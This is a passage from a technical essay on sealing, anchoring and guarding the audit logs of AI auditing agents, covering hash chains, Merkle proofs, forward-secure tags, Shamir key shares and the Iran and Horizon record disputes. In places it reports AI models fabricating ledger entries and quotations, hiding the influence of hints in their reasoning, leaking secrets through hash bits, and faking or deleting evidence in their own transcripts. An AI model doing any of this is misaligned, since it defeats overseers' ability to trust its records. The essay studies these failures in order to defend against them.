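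The researchers also let an AI model that knew all the rules try to sneak in fabrications. It succeeded all 35 times that it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the ledger contained that sentence. The researchers then changed the rule so that each ledger entry could match only one entry in the record, and all 50 further attempts failed. An audit needs this stricter rule because otherwise it could count one failing transcript six times.

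The accounts also need a shared identifier so that someone can match them step by step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes something similar for business software, a single evidence record that ties each decision about an agent's action to the measures that carried it out.

Recording network traffic is the hardest method to evade and the least informative. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices called taps that copy the traffic between a developer's machines. The developer keeps the data, and the overseer receives only signed hashes. Someone can later request random samples to examine in a secure setting. The taps can be very simple because they do not interpret what they copy, and they do not depend on the harness reporting accurately. But a tap misses anything that stays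 within one machine, and if the secure environment encrypts its traffic, the tap records only the encrypted form. For a sealed log, taps would be most useful for showing that unreported sessions took place.

### The agent's explanation

The log will also contain the agent's written reasoning, which is often the easiest part to read. A note such as "the model disabled its monitoring in six cases" is an explanation, and the six conversations are the evidence for it. This is still true if a second recorder logs the note because, as Dai and colleagues observe, a ledger entry can prove that the agent wrote a sentence but not that the sentence is true.

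A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what led it to its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

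METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that written reasoning was more revealing on harder problems. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

In 2026, Dai and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. They asked three models to examine agents' records, quote the passages behind their answers and label which passages rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of passages that did so by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations did not appear in the records.

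An arbiter can use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look. For example, if the agent wrote that it had supplied the opening words of a reply, the prompt field will show whether it did. The arbiter can also infer whether the agent wrote a particular sentence before or after it saw a particular result. But the absence of any mention of a planted instruction is weak evidence that the instruction had no effect, and a persuasive explanation cannot replace a missing transcript.

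Software can catch some unsupported explanations before the finding leaves the environment. The system in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* makes the model name its evidence, which ordinary code then checks. A reported number without a source fails automatically. In the running example, the agent would have to list the step numbers of its six transcripts, and the harness would check that each exists and contains the words the agent quotes. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a bad interpretation of a real one.

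### Running a recorded step again

Re-execution means giving the same model the recorded prompt and settings and checking whether it produces the recorded output. A match is evidence that the entry is genuine, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because language models can give different replies to the same prompt.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Recording the random seed makes these choices repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always picks the most likely token.

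The rest comes from arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0,

because adding 1 to −10²⁰ makes no difference after rounding. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how it divides up the work, including how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one wins, and the rest of the reply then takes a different course.

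*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several remedies for rounding differences. Integer arithmetic avoids most of the rounding, but if numbers exceed the permitted range, the result can still depend on the order of the calculation. If the maximum is 127 and the computer replaces anything higher with 127, (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. Letting numbers wrap round to the bottom of the range solves this. Both sides must also round in the same way.

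Hardware errors are unlikely to explain repeated mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, an audit that used eight devices for 100 hours would have about a one in 40,000 chance of even one such error.

GPUs can reproduce a model's output exactly, but they run more slowly when they do. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

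A tolerance test accepts small differences instead. The checker runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token departs from what that copy would have chosen with the same seed. The copy can process the existing text all at once, which is faster than generating it again token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) could distinguish a model from a heavily compressed copy of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But someone could make a change small enough to stay within the tolerance.

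With either method, the checker should repeat each step separately from its recorded prompt. If it restarts the whole audit, one different word early on may send the agent down another path, and later steps will no longer correspond. It can also save money by checking a random sample. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

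That is less than 4% of the 8,192 steps. But the sample would have the same small chance of including any particular entry, so the checker should always repeat the six steps behind the finding.

Re-running an audit requires someone to keep the exact weights of both the audited model and the auditing model. If an outside provider has retired the auditing model, nobody can repeat its steps. Even a re-run that matches the log perfectly does not show that the log is complete.

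### Storage for 8,192 steps

The log itself is small. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of new text, at about four bytes per token, the total is

8,192 × 2,000 × 4 ≈ 66 million bytes, or 66 MB.

An agent's prompt usually repeats much of the earlier conversation. If the harness saved every prompt in full, at an average of 100,000 tokens, the log would grow to about 3.3 GB. That much space costs about 15 cents at the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a two-terabyte drive. A second recorder would roughly double the space needed, since the ledger in the *Hearsay* experiments took up 1.08 times the space of the records it checked.

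Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for one month costs around 0.01% as much as running a large model on it. At the same prices, storing it for five years would cost about 1% as much.

A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per layer produces about 1.3 MB of intermediate results per token, so recording this internal activity for all 16.4 million new tokens would take more than 21 terabytes. It makes more sense to save hashes of these values and recompute the originals when someone needs them, which is another reason for exact re-execution.

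### Wiping the auditor's memory

Some proposals for AI auditors depend on erasing the agent's memory. Baker and colleagues argue that an AI agent has an advantage over human inspectors because its memory "can be wiped of confidential information". Wiping the memory also protects later audits, as it does in Rowstron's design, because an instruction planted by one developer cannot influence how the agent treats the next.

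Wiping everything destroys the evidence as well as the secrets, so the wipe has to cover the agent but not the log. The harness would first seal the log, then check that the sealed copy was complete, and only then erase the agent's working memory. The next audit would start with a fresh agent that could not read the old log. Unlike a full wipe, this leaves a copy of both sides' secrets in one place, where a thief who broke the encryption could find them.

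Baker and colleagues discuss a similar risk for the training data and user prompts that developers would have to store for verification. They suggest keeping the data encrypted and local, and deleting it quickly, perhaps within days if nothing looks wrong. A sealed log has to be kept until the developer can no longer contest the finding, so a short storage period requires an equally short deadline for objections. They also suggest storing only a small random sample, but that would not work here because a 5% sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the six transcripts.

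## Sealing the log so that changes show

After the audit, the log of 8,192 steps leaves the secure environment and may be stored for years on an ordinary disk. Whoever keeps the disk might have a reason to change the log. The overseer would benefit if the log lost a note in which the agent called a simulated tool broken, and the developer would benefit if the six transcripts were changed to look harmless. A seal ensures that an altered log no longer matches a short number that neither side can change, but it cannot stop anyone from overwriting the disk.

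### Building the seal

The harness begins by hashing each entry. SHA-256, the hash function in Agentic Witnessing, turns an entry of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different entries with the same hash. The harness then links the hashes into a chain. Rowstron starts his chain from

H₀ = hash(corpus hash ‖ session ticket),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The corpus hash summarises the developer's list of file hashes, and the ticket holds the limits on the audit. After each exchange between the agent and the developer's server, both sides compute

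Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ queryᵢ ‖ answerᵢ).

The query is the agent's tool call, and the answer is what the server returned. A sealed log could use the same formula with a whole log entry in place of the query and answer. If someone later changes entry 4,117, H₄₁₁₇ and every later hash up to H₈₁₉₂ will change too. The last hash therefore fixes the content and order of all 8,192 entries.

Both sides have to agree on the exact bytes of an entry. If two programs write the same entry with its fields in a different order, they get different hashes. An unaltered log could then fail the check in front of an arbiter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats a fixed format as part of such a system's security.

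A hash chain gives little protection on its own, because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what AI agents are allowed to do, can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. The secure environment therefore signs the last hash with the private key from the key pair its attestation covers. If the environment destroys that key when the audit ends, nobody can use it to sign a second version later.

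Signing the last hash also protects the end of the log. Tallam ran 2,000 trials, deleting one record at a random position each time. A bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed the rest because the deleted record was the last one, and no later hash depended on it. An attestation of the latest hash brought the rate to 100%. Someone trying to hide evidence would choose which records to delete, and could remove the last 500 entries as easily as one. In the running example, those might be the entries in which the agent repeated the six probes with a corrected tool and found nothing wrong. Before the environment signs, the harness should therefore write a closing entry that gives the total number of steps.

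Next, the environment encrypts each entry with a separate key, so that an arbiter can later open six entries without opening the rest. The hashes should cover the readable text instead of the encrypted version. Some common encryption methods let a person prepare a file that decrypts to different texts under two keys, so a hash of the encrypted file would not prove which text the agent wrote. Another advantage appears in *aiAuthZ*, where the hashes do not depend on the encrypted content, so the chain still passes its checks after the operator erases that content. The keeper of a sealed log could likewise delete the developer's secrets after the deadline for objections and still prove that the audit took place.

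The last step is to publish the signed hash somewhere that neither party controls. This published hash is the commitment.

All of this takes very little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports measurements of a prototype that records, hashes and chains an agent's actions. A typical action took about 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store. At that rate, 8,192 steps would take 0.4 seconds and 4.2 MB. Rowstron's audits lasted 20 to 85 minutes, and the agent spent nearly all of that time waiting for its language model.

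### The public attestation and the private report

Agentic Witnessing produces a public attestation for each question the overseer asks. The agent first sends the developer the current chain hash, its verdict and the number of questions so far. The developer signs these together with a token that identifies the session and the overseer:

developer's signature = sign(Hₖ ‖ verdict ‖ token ‖ question count).

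The agent then adds the question and signs the result with its own key:

public attestation = sign(developer's signature ‖ question).

The attestation ties an answer to a question, a session and a fixed body of evidence without revealing the evidence to the overseer.

The private report contains every question, the full transcript, a description of each decision and the reasons for it, and a short summary for each question. The agent encrypts it with the developer's public key and also sends the overseer a copy, which would be useful if the developer claimed to have lost the file.

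One weakness of the report as evidence is that the chain covers the tool calls, their results and the verdicts, but not the agent's reasons. Rowstron's formula for the report includes encryption but no separate signature, and anyone with the public key can encrypt a file, so a developer might be able to write more favourable reasons around a genuine transcript. A sealed log would avoid this if the harness added the agent's notes to the chain and the environment signed the chain before encrypting the entries.

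### A signature the developer could withhold

The agent cannot issue the public attestation until the developer has signed, and by then the developer has seen the verdict. Rowstron does not discuss what happens if the developer refuses to sign, and reports no test of a refusal. The protocol's formulas suggest that a developer could block an adverse finding by not signing, or at least leave the overseer without a certificate for it.

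In Rowstron's example, researchers want a certificate that their code supports their paper, so they would gain nothing by refusing to countersign. The countersignature also puts pressure on a dishonest developer that has planted misleading text, because the developer must sign a hash covering that text to get a clean attestation. But a developer that has failed a regulator's audit is better off without a certificate, so it has a reason to refuse. The overseer would notice the missing attestation, but the developer could blame a network fault.

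The scheme would lose little by dropping the requirement for the developer's final signature. Both sides already sign the running hash each time they communicate, so by the end of the session the agent holds the developer's signatures over nearly all the evidence. The final signature adds the last exchange and an acknowledgement of the verdict. The environment could issue the finding under its own signature and attach the developer's if it arrived within an hour. Without it, the finding would still stand, and the developer could take its objection to the arbiter.

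Another option is to ask the developer to sign the hash before it learns the verdict. The developer could still refuse to sign, but it could not easily refuse only when the result is bad. This works less well if the developer's own server handles the agent's requests, because a developer that sees the agent return to one file ten times can guess the verdict. It could also disconnect the server partway through the audit. A signature can't prevent that, so the audit rules have to specify how the overseer should treat an audit that the developer cut short.

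### Proving one entry without showing the others

To check entry 4,117 against the final hash of a hash chain, the arbiter also needs the 4,075 entries after it, since each one goes into the calculation. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the arbiter check that entry without seeing the others.

The harness hashes each of the 8,192 entries, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 4,096. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Since 8,192 = 2¹³, this takes 13 rounds. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, at least one round leaves an unpaired hash, and the two sides must agree in advance how to handle it because different methods give different roots. Agent Flight Recorder duplicates the last entry's hash, while the system in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026)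 moves the unpaired hash up a level unchanged.

To prove that entry 4,117 belongs to the log, someone gives the arbiter the entry and the 13 hashes it pairs with on the way up. The arbiter hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 13, hashes again, and continues to the top. If the result equals the published root, the entry is genuine. The proof takes up

13 × 32 = 416 bytes,

and separate proofs for all six transcripts take up less than 2.5 KB. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) reports the same 416 bytes for a batch of 5,000 events, and only 512 bytes for 50,000. The order of the pairs also fixes the entry's position, so nobody can present one transcript as two.

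These hashes can leak information if the harness computes them from the entries alone. The first hash in the proof for entry 4,117 belongs to its neighbour, entry 4,118. Suppose that entry contains only the grader's score for a probe, in a standard wording. Anyone who receives the proof could hash each possible score and see which one matches. To prevent this, the harness adds a salt, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it:

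leaf = hash(salt ‖ entry).

The salt, a random number, stays in the encrypted log, and the arbiter receives it only with the entry it belongs to. A guess at the score is useless without the salt, because the guesser would have to guess that too.

A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it doesn't rule out other entries like it. An arbiter who wants to confirm that the grader flagged only six of the 6,000 probes needs all 6,000 scores.

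### Keys that cannot run backwards

The seal described so far depends on a signature at the end of the audit, so an attacker who breaks into the secure environment at step 5,000 could rewrite the first 4,999 entries before the environment signs them. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to protect the entries that a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the same principle, known as forward security, to access logs.

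The machine gives each entry a tag that only someone with the current key can compute. It then derives the next key with a one-way function, such as a hash, and destroys the old one:

tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, entryᵢ), Kᵢ₊₁ = hash(Kᵢ).

MAC stands for message authentication code, the standard method for making such tags. An attacker who arrives at step 5,000 finds K₅₀₀₀ and can compute every later key, but cannot run the hash backwards to recover K₄₉₉₉. Someone who holds the first key can recompute the sequence and detect a forged tag on an earlier entry.

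Forward security also makes it harder to cut off the end of a log. Suppose the attacker deletes everything after entry 4,900 to make the audit look as if it finished there. The attacker would then need to add a closing entry with a tag made from K₄₉₀₁, which no longer exists. If both sides treat a log without a valid closing entry as incomplete, the arbiter will notice the cut.

Schneier and Kelsey also designed their scheme to stop an attacker from reading earlier entries. This protection would work less well for an auditing agent, because the agent's prompt repeats much of the earlier conversation. An attacker who breaks in at step 5,000 could read whatever is still in the prompt, even if the older log entries stay encrypted.

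Whoever holds the first key can check the tags but can also forge them, so the developer would have no reason to trust the result if the overseer held it. Digital signatures avoid this problem because anyone can check a signature with a public key, which can't be used to make one. In an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the scheme to signatures and calls that version far more practical. Kelsey adds that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The attacker in the example can therefore write anything from step 5,000 onwards.

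### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Sealing a log does not stop an overseer from changing the standard by which it judges the log. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) addressed a similar problem in *Accountable Algorithms*, an article about automated decisions by governments and companies. They proposed that the decision-maker publish a commitment to its rule before it decides any cases. It can later prove that it applied that rule without disclosing the rule, by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They call the aim procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixes one rule before it knows whom the rule will favour and then applies it to everyone.

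In the running example, the overseer could write down its rule, including the pass mark, and publish

c = hash(rule ‖ r),

where r is a long random number. It needs r for the same reason that the log entries need salts. If the developer knew everything except the pass mark, it could try all 6,001 values from 0 to 6,000 and find the one that gives c. With r included, the developer learns nothing about the rule, and the overseer cannot produce a different rule that matches c.

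The overseer could still cheat by publishing a separate commitment for every possible pass mark and later revealing the most convenient one. Adding the commitment to the start of Rowstron's chain would prevent this:

H₀ = hash(corpus hash ‖ session ticket ‖ c).

Each log would then belong to exactly one rule.

Random choices need similar protection. If the agent examines a random sample of files, a developer that knew the seed could clean up just those files, and an overseer that chose the seed could steer the sample towards files it already suspected. *Accountable Algorithms* uses the American visa lottery to show how commitments can keep an operator from choosing the winners. In an audit, each side could commit to a secret number and reveal it once both commitments are public. The two numbers together would determine the seed.

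Even with a commitment, people can disagree about how to interpret the rule. A zero-knowledge proof could easily cover the final count, but proving the agent's judgement of each reply would take a great deal of computation. Showing the rule and the entries to an arbiter is much simpler.

### Where to publish the hash

Someone can make two versions of a log that share the first 5,000 entries and then diverge, each with a valid chain and a valid Merkle tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues created forks like this at ten points in a 10,000-event log. Checking the chain and the tree detected none of them, but comparing the logs with hashes published earlier exposed all ten. Publishing a hash for this purpose is called anchoring.

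The simplest form is a timestamp service, which receives a hash and returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), its Merkle trees allow short proofs that the list has not split into different versions. A public blockchain spreads the list over many computers, so users don't have to trust any single operator.

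The table compares the cost of anchoring the running example once every 100 steps, which takes 82 anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues rated the cost of the timestamp service and the transparency log but did not measure it. For the blockchain, they measured the computation on a test network and assumed typical fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency.

| Where | Whom both sides must trust | If someone anchors two versions | Cost of 82 anchors |
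|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp service | The service's operator | Both get a valid timestamp | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Both appear in a public list | Low |
| Ethereum | No single operator | Both appear, and the earlier one counts | About $565 |
| A cheaper network built on Ethereum | No single operator for the final record | Both appear, and the earlier one counts | About $0.19 |

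These prices are for putting only one hash onto the blockchain each time. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) reports that storing 1,000 separate hashes took about 23 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. One anchor in Agent Flight Recorder took about 92,000.

A blockchain is most useful when the parties have no intermediary they both accept. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamp service or transparency log may be the better choice where the parties have agreed on one beforehand. A regulator and a developer can agree on one when they settle the terms of the audit. Rival states may find it harder to agree, but they could exchange signed copies of the hash and each keep one.

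A timestamp service may also carry more weight in a European court. *Mandato* (2026) explains that under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a timestamp from a qualified provider gives the record a presumption of integrity, so the other side would have to show that someone had changed it. But a timestamp service may validly timestamp 16 different sessions without revealing to anyone that there were 16. Combining methods covers this gap. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the work of AI agents, adds both a timestamp and a Merkle log entry to each signed record.

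Frequent anchoring leaves an attacker less time to change entries undetected. At one step per second, anchoring every 100 steps leaves at most 100 seconds of entries unprotected, while anchoring every 1,000 steps leaves up to about 17 minutes. But each anchor also sends a message out of the secure environment, and its timing shows how fast the audit is progressing. A compromised agent could also reword its notes until the first few bits of a hash encoded part of a secret. The environment should therefore publish hashes on a fixed schedule, and the two sides should count them when they work out how much an audit could leak.

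An anchor gives only the latest possible time for an entry. If the hash of entry 4,117 became public at noon, the agent wrote that entry by noon, but may have written it hours earlier.

### What the seal cannot prove

The *Hearsay* experiments showed that a log can be false or incomplete and still pass every check of its seal. The danger also exists outside experiments. Brömme recounts that investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found that AI agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts.

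The seal also cannot recover a lost log. If the only copy disappears, the published hash proves that a log existed, but no one can learn anything about the six transcripts from it.

The log's signatures may become less secure over time, because a future quantum computer could forge many of the signature types used today. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) proposes newer types for records that have to last for many years. A hash that is already public offers some protection, since a forger who could imitate the signature still could not find a different log with the same hash. Encryption has no similar safeguard, because a thief could copy the sealed log now and decrypt it later if a way is found.

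The most serious weakness is the hardware. The seal depends on the attestation being true and on nobody getting inside the secure environment. Rowstron acknowledges that these environments leak information through side channels, such as the time a model takes to produce each word. In 2025, two attacks called WireTap and TEE.fail used physical access to Intel server processors to extract their attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker could run a fraudulent harness and certify it as the approved one, and every hash, signature and anchor that followed would be valid.

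Anchoring limits the damage if someone steals a key after the audit, because the thief cannot change a hash that is already public. It does not help if the attacker had the key from the start. In Rowstron's design, the developer starts the auditing agent, though it can use a cloud provider's machines. Keeping the machine where neither side controls it would make such an attack harder for the developer, but would give the building's owner the same opportunity.

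## Who holds the log and the keys

A seal reveals changes to the log, but someone still has to keep the encrypted file for years, and someone has to keep the key. These should be different people, so that neither of them, nor a thief who steals from only one, can read the log.

Storing the file is the easier job. The developer, the overseer and an outside company can each keep an encrypted copy, so none of them can destroy the log by wiping its own disk. The published commitment covers the readable text, so they can't check their encrypted copies against it. The secure environment should also sign a hash of the encrypted file, so that each keeper can check its copy for damage without decrypting it.

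With several copies in different hands, the easiest way to destroy the log is to delete the key.

### Five places to keep the key

The table assumes that at least three parties keep copies of the encrypted file, and that the key shares follow a three-of-five rule.

| Who holds the key | Who can open the log too early | Who can block opening | Who can destroy the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, by deleting the key |
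| Overseer | The overseer | The overseer | The overseer, by deleting the key |
| Arbiter | The arbiter, or a thief who breaks into its office | The arbiter | The arbiter, by losing the key |
| Attested program | Anyone who defeats the hardware | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever runs the machine |
| Five holders of key shares | Any three holders | Any three holders | Any three holders, by deleting their shares |

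Agentic Witnessing uses the first arrangement, so the developer can open the private report when that helps its case and otherwise keep it shut or say that it has lost the key. The overseer has a copy of the encrypted file but can't read it without that key. A court might order the developer to decrypt the report, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has really lost the key. The developer also keeps what Rowstron calls an evidence locker, a store of all the messages it exchanged during the audit, and shares it only if it has to.

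If the overseer holds the key instead, it could read the developer's secrets the day after the audit, which would make the secure environment pointless. It could also deliberately lose the key if the log showed that its own test was faulty.

An arbiter has less reason to cheat, but a single mistake or burglary at its office could expose the log or lose it. Few courts have guarded a key that a foreign intelligence service might want. Under a treaty, the arbiter may not exist until there is a dispute.

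The key could instead stay inside a second secure environment, where an attested program releases it only on an order the arbiter has signed. Nobody then has to trust a person to follow the rule. But Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE*, a paper on who should hold the keys in electronic elections, that such an environment lasts only while its machine is running. The operator can save the environment's state and restore it later, but that allows a rollback attack, in which someone restores an old state, uses the key and leaves no record of it.

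Keeping a key safe for years is also difficult. Gloria Z argues that once someone finds and patches a flaw in a chip's firmware, users should immediately treat every machine with the old version as insecure. A program that guards a key for five years would probably have to move it to new firmware several times, and someone could steal or lose the key during each move.

Key shares avoid relying on any single holder, but they work only if the holders are really independent.

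### Splitting a key among five holders

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret among five people so that any three can recover it while any two learn nothing. The secret is a, the height at x = 0 of a curve of the form a + bx + cx², and each person receives a different point on the curve, away from x = 0. Exactly one such curve passes through any three points with different values of x, so three people can find the curve and read off a. Two people can't, because infinitely many such curves pass through their two points.

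Suppose that the key is the number 42. The secure environment picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and forms

q(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

It then works out q(1) to q(5) and keeps only the remainder after dividing each by 101, a prime number larger than the key. For example, q(3) = 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves 37. The five shares are

64, 96, 37, 89 and 50.

Any three holders can now find q(0). For holders 1, 2 and 3 the formula is

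3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, and −59 + 101 = 42.

Holders 3, 4 and 5 get the same answer with different multipliers:

10 × 37 − 15 × 89 + 6 × 50 = −665, and −665 + 7 × 101 = 42.

If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they know the key is 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 plus the missing third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each possibility gives a different key. Two holders therefore know no more about the key than someone with no shares, however powerful their computers. A real key has 256 bits and needs a much larger prime, but the arithmetic is the same.

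The environment would make the shares before the first step of the audit and check that they reproduce the key. It would then encrypt each share for its holder, send the shares out, and delete the curve. It would delete the key after encrypting the log. It should also publish a hash of every share. Otherwise a holder who wanted to keep the log from being opened could submit a wrong number, and the arbiter would not know whose share was wrong.

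Since every entry in the sealed log has a separate key, the environment would make and split one key for each step that the audit allows. For 8,192 steps, each holder would store about

8,192 × 32 = 262,144 bytes,

or a quarter of a megabyte. To open the six transcripts, three holders would each send six shares, and the other 8,186 entries would stay shut.

### The odds, and what collusion does to them

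Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, whether by theft, bribery or pressure, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the arbiter needs the log. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

With 10% in the same formula, the chance that at least three are unavailable is about 0.86%. Both chances are far lower than with one holder.

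| Rule | Unauthorised opening | Failure to open |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three of three | 0.01% | 27% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |

The rule that requires all three holders is the safest against theft but the most likely to fail. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, used it for its own election in 2025. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one of the three trustees lost his key, so nobody could decrypt the result and the society had to annul the vote. It then changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees, according to heise online's *WTF*.

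All these percentages assume that the holders fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in software used by all five holders exposes every share at once, the chance of unauthorised opening rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Any three holders could also collude to open the log at any time, and the formula does not account for how likely that is.

Partial collusion can make five holders worse than one. Suppose the overseer has chosen two of the five and they will do as it asks. It then needs only one of the other three, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

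1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If the developer has chosen two of the holders and they refuse to cooperate, opening the log requires all three of the others, and it fails 27% of the time. That is almost three times the risk with a single independent holder.

Elections that divide a key among several trustees can still leave one organisation in control. In Franklin County, Idaho, officials tried a threshold system in 2022 with ordinary citizens as trustees. Benaloh and colleagues found that the citizens used devices and software supplied to them, and that the election administrator kept the devices in its own safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Swiss Post runs its four keys on four different operating systems, but the teams in charge all appear to work under its authority. Organisers have an understandable motive for keeping copies, since voters will blame them rather than a volunteer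 if a lost key ruins the election. An overseer who had to explain a lost audit log would also be tempted to keep copies of the keys.

Benaloh and colleagues suggest giving the key shares to secure environments on hardware from different makers. Each machine would log every decryption and attest to it, so outsiders could see whether anyone had used the key. But the machines would decrypt whatever the administrator sent them. For a sealed log, each machine would also have to check the arbiter's order before releasing its share.

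A better panel for most audits would be five bodies outside the dispute, such as a court registry, an escrow company, a university, a standards body and a foreign regulator, each choosing its own software. If the developer and overseer each insist on a share, the scheme still works with three neutral holders. The overseer would have a 0.7% chance of getting the two neutral shares it needs to open the log improperly without the developer. If the developer refused to help with a legitimate opening, it would fail about 5% of the time. The developer can't have a veto, because a guilty developer would use it, though rival states may find this hard to accept.

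Shamir's method also allows unequal shares. An arbiter with two points on the curve would need only one other holder to open the log, and any three of the other holders could still open it without the arbiter. This makes a legitimate opening easier, but also makes the arbiter a more attractive target.

### The recordings in Iran

In February 2021, Iran stopped several kinds of monitoring that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. To avoid a complete gap, it reached a temporary understanding with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that let the agency continue necessary monitoring for up to three months. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would keep recording certain information, then hand it over if sanctions ended and erase it otherwise.

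Some people objected that Iran could destroy the evidence. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that confidence would be gone anyway if there was no agreement at the end. Crisis Group reports that he thought the agency would be "flying blind" without the arrangement. Recordings that might survive were better than none, but they also gave Iran something to bargain with.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that in May the two sides agreed to keep the data for another month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding but had decided not to erase the data for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran did not reply to the agency's letters, and the IAEA had only informal indications that the equipment was still running. The equipment needed servicing every three months, so Iran could put the record at risk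 just by keeping the technicians out.

Four of the cameras had been in a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, where there was an incident on 23 June. Iran removed them, and IAEA inspectors did not see them until September. One was destroyed and another badly damaged. The inspectors recovered and sealed the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. The IAEA asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

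Later that month, the IAEA reported a new arrangement under which the storage media would carry both an IAEA seal and an Iranian one. Two seals make it harder for either side to open a recording secretly, but they don't protect it from the owner of the building where it is stored. Copies kept elsewhere would have provided that protection. If Iran had encrypted the copies and split the key, the IAEA could have held a copy without being able to watch it.

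When one of the month-by-month extensions ran out and Iran said nothing, nobody outside the country knew whether the recordings still existed. The rules for a sealed log should therefore require its holder to keep it if a deadline passes without a decision.

### The Horizon audit data

In Britain, the Post Office controlled access to the records it used to accuse subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, and it obtained hundreds of convictions.

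Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on each branch's transactions, which could have helped show whether a shortfall was real. Subpostmasters could not get this data themselves. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for it, and its contract limited how many requests it could make without paying extra.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found serious failures of investigation and disclosure, and in some cases the Post Office had prosecuted without obtaining the audit data. The court also quoted advice that a lawyer, Simon Clarke, gave the Post Office in August 2013 after hearing of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults.

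In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Fujitsu staff had been able to change branch transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A hash of the data, published outside Fujitsu, could have exposed later changes, but it would not have helped a subpostmaster whose data nobody had requested. An accused party therefore also needs a way to get the record without going through its accuser.

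### The erased search results at OpenAI

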